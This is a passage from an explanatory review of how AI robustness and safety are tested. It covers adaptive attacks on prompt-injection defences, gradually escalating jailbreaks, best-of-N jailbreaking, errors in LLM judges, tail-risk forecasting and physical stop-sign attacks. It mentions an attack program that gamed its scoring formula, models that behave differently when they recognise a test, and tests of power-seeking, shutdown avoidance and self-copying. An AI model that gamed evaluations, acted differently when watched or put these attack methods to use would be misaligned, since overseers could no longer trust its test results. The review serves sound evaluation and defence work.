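Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge. In each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares one run of a program with the combined results of many people. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program.

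Some success rates in the contest's detailed tables are very low because the tables count successes per submission. With MELON in place, only 0.4% of submissions worked against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. This is weaker protection than it appears, because 0.4% is one success in 250 submissions, and a few hundred people can make that many quickly. A few entries are 0.0%, which seems to conflict with the claim that every challenge was beaten. Rounding could explain this, as could the contest's stricter rule that the agent also had to finish the user's own task.

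The models in this study are out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* refers to recent system cards for GPT-6.2, and the tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 provide newer evidence about deployed safeguards. The 2025 percentages therefore should not be applied to current products. But a developer who reports near-zero attack success on a fixed list today is offering the same kind of evidence that most of these 12 defences had, and that evidence is not convincing without an adaptive test.

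### How weak tests mislead

A gradient attack calculates how the model's output changes with small changes to the input, and uses that slope to search for an input the model gets wrong. Some defences make the slope zero almost everywhere. Others randomise it, or chain so many calculations together that it shrinks to nothing or becomes too large to use. The inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attack that estimates the slope from points spread over a wider area can find them.

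Athalye and colleagues list signs that this has happened: an attacker who can read the whole model (a white-box attacker) does worse than one who cannot, many small steps do worse than one large one, or random guessing finds failures that a gradient attack missed. The first sign appeared in the developers' own results for thermometer encoding, where a white-box attack left 80% accuracy but adversarial examples taken from a different model left only 67%.

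Giving an attack too little computation has a similar effect. The original test of one randomised defence in the 2018 study took a single step along the gradient, and the repeat test cut the defence's accuracy to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues report that repeating an attack from new starting points can lower accuracy by 10% or more. They also found a classifier so noisy that it mislabelled the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by sending the picture repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, 14 submissions give a slightly better than even chance of at least one wrong label.

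Language models are hard to test because attacks on them take so much computation. One widely used gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Testers are tempted to stop early, and a defence can then appear robust only because the attack was cut short.

Fixed lists of old attacks fail for a different reason: developers can see them. Several of the 12 language-model defences had been trained on known attacks, so testing them on similar attacks measured what they had memorised. Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether a known problem has come back in a new model, and OpenAI uses them for this. OpenAI also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases,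 the opposite of what most people would expect. Those experiments tested whether models follow instructions, not whether they withstand attack, but a fixed list of jailbreaks is probably just as easy to recognise.

A test may also end too soon. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a research post of 13 November, Anthropic makes recommendations based on its own testing. It objects to single-prompt tests because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard gives the example of a user who plans a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless, so the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation.

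Anthropic addresses this by having one model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Scoring whole conversations instead of single messages changes the score a great deal. If a model handles 98% of messages correctly and its errors are independent, it gets through a 20-message conversation without an error 67% of the time. In a real escalation, later messages are harder to handle than the first, so the true figure could be lower.

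The post also criticises refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not give a person in crisis the support and directions to human help they need. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together, because a filter that blocks every prompt would get a perfect score if only harmful compliance were measured.

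Finally, testers have to decide whether each answer is harmful. With thousands of answers to grade, they usually use another language model, known as a judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such judges. They gave four openly available models 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, both directly and through several kinds of attack. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that a first judge had marked as harmful. Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, on which guessing would be right half the time. Their average accuracy was below 60%.

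By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22% (the text mistakenly gives this as the percentage of harmless answers). Most of the first judge's flags were therefore false alarms, which inflate the attack success rate. The effect is worst for attacks that generate many answers and stop at the first one the judge marks as harmful. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags just one harmless answer in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, and the tester will record a success even though the model produced no harmful answers. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

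Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, corrects for false alarms. With a precision of 25%, a reported 80% becomes 20%. Collecting several flagged answers per request also helps. Adding more judges does not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes and sometimes agree almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. When Schwinn and colleagues kept only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy rose only to 70%.

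"Coin flip" fairly describes only these difficult cases. The sample left out answers that the first judge had passed as safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. For the same reason, the study cannot measure how much harm judges miss. Missed harm matters more in a safety argument, because it makes the system look stronger than it is. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also found that judges may pass an answer containing harmful information because it includes a warning.

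Judge error does not explain the results on the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They had good reason to, because one of their attack programs learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring formula without testing the defence. AgentDojo tests whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, so its results do not depend on judging how harmful a text sounds.

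### Testing the test

An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak, and researchers have built tools to tell which. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released one, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four attacks on an image classifier and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Three use gradients. The fourth is a random search that needs only the model's output scores, so it can expose defences that merely hide the gradient. Users have almost nothing to tune, so they are less likely to run a weak test by accident. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

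AutoAttack has become a standard first test for image classifiers. It searches for new failing inputs on each model but uses the same methods against every defence, so it is not a fully adaptive attack. It can miss weaknesses in defences that behave randomly, change during use or add a separate detector.

Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini proposed the binarization test in 2022. The tester replaces the defended network's final layer with one that has only two possible answers, and trains that layer to give one answer for the original picture and the other for a chosen point within the permitted distance. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that cannot find it is too weak for that network. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. Passing is weaker evidence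 than failing, because an attack may find the planted example and still miss others. Because the test replaces the final layer, it can also overlook a defence that hides the gradient there.

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues published indicators of attack failure, which testers can use to check a single run of an attack and identify what to repair. The indicators cover only faults that have already been catalogued.

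AttackBench, which Cinà and others released in 2024, ranks attacks instead of defences. They gave more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks the same budget of queries on the same image models, and scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful change any of them found. Only a few did consistently well, and some contained programming errors that kept them from finding good solutions or from running at all. Testers can use the ranking to avoid poor implementations. But the scores are relative to the best result in the collection, so a model failure that every attack misses does not affect them, and the best attack on ordinary models may be a poor choice against an unusual defence.

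All four tools were designed for images and for a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change. Language models have no agreed limit of this kind, and Nasr and colleagues found automated attacks on them less reliable than the standard image attacks. Testers can still use one simple check from image testing, which is to run the attack on the same model without the defence. If the attack fails there as well, as the AgentDojo template did on GPT-5 Mini, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. Even an attack that succeeds on the undefended model may fail against the defended one only because the tester did not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence, and that researchers spend time trying to break their own defences by hand.

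### Objections

Researchers who want to show that testing is poor have an incentive to pick defences they expect to break. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences for variety, keeping only one where two seemed likely to fail in the same way. If they had drawn the defences at random, the failure of all 13 would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of comparable defences were breakable. They published the result for every defence they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

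The 2018 study is less open to this criticism, because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. Seven failures out of nine is a real failure rate for that group, though the group is small and old. The 2025 study is more open to it, because Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside material. In most of their scenarios, an injected instruction could not change such an agent's plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These agents can do only a limited range of tasks, but within that range they are a counterexample to the idea that every defence breaks. The three studies therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a new defence is to fail, but they do show that defences that later fail have often scored well on weak tests. Such a score alone is poor evidence that a defence will hold.

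Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the published figures for the two defences in their study that relied on adversarial training without obfuscated gradients. The developers of the better one searched for the worst permitted change at every stage of training, so the model was always trained on attacks against its current weaknesses. Their own tests had also looked for the warning signs of a useless gradient. This suggests that careful testing can produce a figure that outsiders fail to lower. But the figures were modest, at 47% robust accuracy for one model and about 15%, under a tighter limit, for the other. Both classifiers therefore got more than half of attacked pictures wrong, even though their published figures held up. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that were not part of the training.

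The objection most relevant to deployment is that these studies assume a very capable attacker. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When they attacked filters, their search program also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider often doesn't. A company might reasonably deploy a defence that stops casual misuse, particularly where a failure does little damage. It can also suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

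Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is right for a difference of seconds but would be wrong for a difference of months, and most deployed safeguards probably fall somewhere between. This objection does little to support the defences in the 2025 study, because successful searches typically needed about 100 attempts or fewer, and contest participants succeeded without seeing any filter's confidence. A developer who wants to argue that a breakable safeguard is still good enough has to measure the effort an attacker needs, which an attack success rate with no stated budget leaves out.

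## Forecasting failures and progress from robustness tests

An attack success rate describes attempts already made. Before a release, a developer also needs to know about the far larger number of attempts that users will make later. A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. Several research teams have tried to predict a model's later failures from a small test. Forecasters have also tried to predict how fast robustness will improve across the field, which matters to anyone counting on better safeguards in the next generation of models.

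### From the worst test results to rarer ones

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A test that records one answer per query misses this. If 100 harmful requests each get one refusal, the rule of three supports only the claim that such requests succeed less than about 3% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same 100 requests by estimating the probability p that each one produces the harmful output. Two requests may both be refused in the test, but one with a p of 1 in 1,000 is a much greater concern than one with a p of 1 in a billion.

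In a test of 1,000 queries, the largest p indicates roughly what one query in 1,000 can do, and the tenth largest indicates what one in 100 can do. The developer wants the figure for one query in 100,000 or one in a million, and the test is too small to contain such a query. Jones and colleagues therefore look for a pattern in the largest values and extend it. They first convert each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

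score = −log(−log p)

Any score, however high or low, corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a straight line through the scores never leads to an impossible probability. The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1%, 0 when p is 37%, and 4.6 when p is 99%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. For many distributions, the share of cases above a given level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, once the level is high enough, so the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. Nobody has proved that the scores of language-model queries behave like this, but Jones and colleagues offer an informal argument for it and check the forecasts against data.

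Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above Q is 1/n, so the line is

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Since log(1/n) equals −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this equation with log n + b. The paper's next equation has log n − b, which appears to be a sign error.

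Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries for the same dangerous information and fits a line that passes through a score of −1.5 at one query in 100 and −1.0 at one in 1,000. On this line, the score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer. In the equation, a is about −4.6 and b is about −11.5.

| Rarity of the query | Score | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | test |
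| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% | forecast |

With the minus sign, the formula would give a score of 5 at one in 100,000, which corresponds to a p above 99%. It would also give 3.5 at one in 100, where the line has to pass through −1.5, so anyone who used the printed formula would soon notice that it didn't fit the data.

The n in this calculation counts only requests of the tested kind. If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and one in a million is a request of this kind, it receives 1,000 of them a day and reaches 100,000 after about three months. A developer who doesn't know how common such requests are can't turn the forecast into a date.

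### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help without refusing to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

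Across all these settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts tend to overestimate the risk. That is the better direction for a safety decision, although it could lead a developer to delay a release unnecessarily. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of −log p). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, because the many ordinary queries in the sample largely determine what it predicts for the rare ones.

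The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline, a factor of about 250. However, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or more than 3,000-fold. A developer who sees a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

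These errors mostly concern very small probabilities. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues usually defined the harmful output as one particular sentence, whose probability they could compute in a single pass through the model. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of any one sentence is far below the probability of a harmful answer. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term for the substance. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When they predicted whether that query would succeed more than half the time, they were right in 75% of cases. This experiment is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it covered only one model.

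The same line can be used to estimate how common bad queries are, such as the share of queries that succeed more than half the time, when none in the test did. These estimates were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about six, while the baseline was off by a factor of more than 4,000. The line can also be used to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output if every query runs once. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000.

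Jones and colleagues also tested the method on behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. They generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no tested prompt had led the model to choose the bad answer more than half the time, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was off by 0.18, so the advantage is small. Answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what a model does when it acts.

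In another trial, they used the forecasts to decide whether a red team should spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the choice changed the result by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

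### What the forecast assumes about users

All these results depend on the assumptions that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that their senders do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest that developers sample queries from earlier use or a small trial release. The assumptions are reasonable for the system-prompt experiment, where businesses are not trying to make the model misbehave, but much less reasonable for requests about weapons.

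In the invented example, a query that works 37% of the time turns up once in 100,000 attempts. As with any estimate from random prompts, that rarity stops protecting the system once somebody finds the query and reuses it or posts it online, and an adaptive attacker searches for such queries from the start. The forecast therefore gives some evidence about unskilled misuse and about users who trigger a failure by accident, but very little about a determined expert.

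Jones and colleagues point out that a direct search for failures can turn up some that are too rare to occur in use and miss others by searching in the wrong place. A developer can use the search to find weaknesses and the forecast to estimate how often ordinary use will trigger weaknesses of the kind already in the test.

Their largest extrapolation is also small compared with the scale of a real product. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. They think the method would extend to larger scales with only a little more extrapolation on the graph. It might, but each further factor of ten increases the risk that the trend departs from a straight line.

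*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n later queries exceeds a danger threshold. If a share F of queries stays below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9% and 1,000 queries, it is 63%. The paper reports a reliable forecast after estimating F on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and applying it to the other 70%. This is an easy test, because the second group is only 2.3 times as large as the first. The set also consists of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so unless the researchers kept all the paraphrases of a query together, the two groups were near copies of each other. If no test query exceeds the threshold, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, a simple count puts F at 100% and the forecast risk at zero for any number of later queries.

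Attackers can also repeat one request many times with small variations. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used the results of the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000. Their average error for text was 4.4 percentage points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a similar forecast from a small number of attempts per request. In its results for GPT-4.1-mini, the ranking of the attack methods reversed as the number of attempts grew.

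For example, suppose attack A always works on half of the harmful requests and never on the other half, while attack B has a 1% chance of working on any request at each attempt. With one attempt per request, A succeeds on 50% of requests and B on 1%. After 100 attempts per request, A has still succeeded on only 50%, but B has succeeded on about 63%. After 1,000, B has succeeded on practically every request. A developer who measured only single attempts would have focused on stopping A.

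### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for cases when the straight-line forecast goes wrong. Their example is a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million queries. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion queries would contain about a hundred. If these prompts are much more dangerous than the others, the forecast will be too low however carefully the developer fits the line, because the line is based only on the others.

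The forecast is also too low if the scores of rarer queries climb faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum show that ordinary sampling noise biases the forecast too. The method places the top score in a test of 1,000 queries at a rarity of about one in 1,000, but on the graph's logarithmic scale the top score is on average rarer than that. The fitted line therefore climbs too fast, and the forecast tends to be too high. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low.

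On real user prompts, the error went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and set p to the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

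The difference between the two studies probably comes from the queries. Jones and colleagues generated all 100,000 queries about a substance from a single instruction to a single model, so the queries were likely to resemble one another. The users of a deployed chatbot normally write about all kinds of subjects, and a few write things unlike anything in the sample, so a developer should not assume that the cautious bias in the original results will carry over.

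Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and measure the error. They then adjust the model to reduce that error. This can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore keeps only the adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

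They tested it on a password game, in which a language model is told never to reveal a secret password and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were of a much stronger kind, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank about eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which is designed only to lower the risk, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

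In a second experiment, a small program learned to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from simply training the program to perform well. After a statistical correction to both forecasts, the method reduced the error 52-fold and training for performance reduced it 26-fold.

The method is still some way from use on commercial models. The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they designed both main experiments so that the original forecast would fail. In their first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, as they did under ordinary safety training. A gentler version left the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, but reduced the squared error only about threefold.

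Training a model against a measurement can also make the measurement unreliable. The risk score in the password game covers only the first word fragment of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, which leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before training and in none afterwards. Ordinary safety training gave the same result.

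Forecasts can still fail when attackers change their methods. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from about 3 to about 14. Training removed most of this error, but only because they had samples of the later attacks to train on. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, given enough queries. A test set that closely matches real use can therefore give a badly wrong forecast of the worst failure.

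### Forecasts for the field

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of progress on four machine-learning benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best result any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark measured robustness as accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, the standard set of small images. The others were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (video recognition).

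| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of forecasts. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that machine-learning capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties were advancing slowly.

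The figures for that year give his reading only weak support. The robustness result was low but within the forecasters' 90% range, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were outside theirs. The MATH result also depended on chance timing. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and its developers released it on the day the forecasts came due. If they had released it a day later, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast by more points than robustness did, and the contest's results would have looked mixed.

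A gap between forecast and result also depends on how good the forecasters are. Hypermind's prizes were about $20 per participant for each question, and its software limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for the following year on MATH and MMLU, where the best results had reached 69.6% and 86.4%. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had expected about the right amount of progress on both. Since progress that surprised one group was roughly what another had predicted, "faster than forecast" is a poor measure of how fast progress is.

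The review does not return to CIFAR-10, so the contest's comparison between robustness and capability covers only a single year. The repeat tests of 2018 allow a longer comparison. In those tests, the better adversarially trained classifier kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the contest used the same limit on changes, the record rose by almost 20 points in about four years, or about five points a year. That is slow compared with MATH, but it is steady progress, and robust accuracy is unusually hard to improve because a better attack can lower the score of every model on the list. Better mathematics problems do not lower the scores that models have already earned.

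The more basic objection is that one image benchmark is a poor measure of safety. The CIFAR-10 test covers only tiny changes to small pictures, not failures such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a car misreading a sign with a sticker on it. A developer can make either product safer with filters, monitoring or a second sensor without improving the CIFAR-10 score. Deployed systems could therefore become safer even if robustness research stalls, and they could become more dangerous despite progress in that research because people trust them with more.

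Steinhardt's reading has some support. Robust accuracy is one of the few safety-related properties with a long record of measurements. The best classifier in 2022 reached only 66.6%, so it still got a third of the images wrong under changes that would hardly affect a person's ability to recognise them, although researchers had known about the problem for almost nine years. This is fair evidence that one well-defined robustness problem was hard, but weak evidence about safety in general.

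A broader forecast covers attackers who are not limited to small changes. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* had 77 forecasters and a median date of August 2026. Half of the probability lay between July 2024 and July 2029, and a sixth lay after the end of 2030. Another quarter lay before the end of July 2024, which had already passed with the question still open, so some forecasters had probably not updated their answers. The forecast is no basis for planning a release around future robustness, because its range is wide and partly out of date.

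### Whether larger models are more robust

Developers can also hope that robustness will improve by itself as models grow, like many other abilities. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, tested this in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* on the Pythia family of language models. These models come in many sizes but share a similar design and the same training data, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. The researchers adapted each model to simple yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, then attacked it by adding ten tokens to the end of the text.

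Without any defence, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and noisy. On film reviews, the typical attack success rate rose twice from one model to the next larger one. Models of the same size could differ a lot in robustness depending on the random starting values for their final training, or on which of several nearly finished versions the researchers used. These differences sometimes outweighed the effect of a tenfold difference in size. A developer who tests one large model and one small one could therefore easily find the opposite of the general trend.

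The trend became much clearer with adversarial training. The researchers started with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models learned to resist the attack in fewer rounds and ended up more robust. They were also more robust to attacks they had not trained on. After ten rounds of training, an attack on film reviews that ran for three times as many steps as in training succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Training against a random-token attack gave only the larger models any protection against a gradient attack.

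Increasing a model's size therefore does little for robustness on its own but helps considerably when combined with training against attacks. However, the comparison favours the larger models, because each round of training uses more computation for them and FAR.AI did not give the small models the same total computation. The results also do not follow a neat formula like those that let developers predict a language model's general performance from its size, so nobody can use them to predict how robust a model ten times as large would be. The attack is also narrow, since someone trying to get an email past a spam filter can rewrite the whole message.

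Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven openly available chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. They sent each model the same 250 prompts, which ranged from direct harmful requests to disguised ones, and had another language model grade the answers. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, first including partly harmful answers and then counting only those the grading model rated fully usable.

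| Model | Parameters | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their result leaves the question open. The rank correlation between size and the first measure was −0.64, meaning that larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers. If size made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test would often miss a real effect of moderate strength. The models also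 differ in developer, training data and safety training, any of which could hide an effect of size or create the appearance of one.

The result depends on how harm is defined. If the models are ranked by fully harmful answers, the correlation becomes positive, at about 0.3, so the larger models look slightly worse. This ranking is based on very few answers, since 1.2% of 250 prompts is only three. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models being compared. No person has yet validated its judgments, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than it had reported.

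These problems can distort comparisons between model generations. Niloy and Rahaman first graded the answers with a simple program that looked for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the attack success rate rose from 16.8% for Llama 3 to 40.8% for its successor, Llama 3.1. With the language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, too close to tell apart. The program's list of phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 Llama 3.1 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

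## Tests on vehicles, medical systems and other complete systems

A robustness score usually describes one model, but a car or a hospital uses that model as one part of a larger system. In a typical self-driving car, a detector finds objects in each camera frame and a tracker links the detections over time. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. A stop sign appears in dozens of frames, so the car may still stop in time if the detector misses the sign in half of them.

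Later parts of the system, such as sensor fusion and route planning, may also amplify a fault in perception, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Something similar happened without an attacker in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), US crash investigators found that the car had detected her about six seconds before the collision. It would therefore have passed a test of whether it could detect an object in the road, but the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never produced a workable plan to avoid her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

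### Stop signs in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published attacks that use a printed pattern to hide a stop sign from a detector. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance bands. They then ran a simulated car that detected the stop sign at the measured rates. The car used standard designs for tracking, planning and control, and made ten runs at each test speed, from 25 to 35 mph.

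On average, the attacks hid the sign about 45% of the time, and the strongest reached 71%, but the simulated car never ran the sign. The attacks worked best at long range, where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system, the tracker drops an object only after six frames in a row without a detection. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in a given six consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

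The attack accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71% miss rate. That rate is an average over the nine distance bands, and YOLO v2, the detector in that test, rarely finds distant signs. By the same average, it missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three attacks to work at the distances where missing the sign affects whether the car can stop in time. The table covers only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

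| Attack and detector | Sign missed, original attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Runs through the sign, original | Runs through the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

An attack with a miss rate of 71.2% caused no violations, while one with a miss rate of 62.3% caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. The component score could not rank the attacks by danger because it does not reflect where the misses occur.

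The paper's conclusion that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system is broader than its results support. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Collisions occurred in about 47% of runs with an earlier attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide the pedestrian wearing it. The paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the attack.

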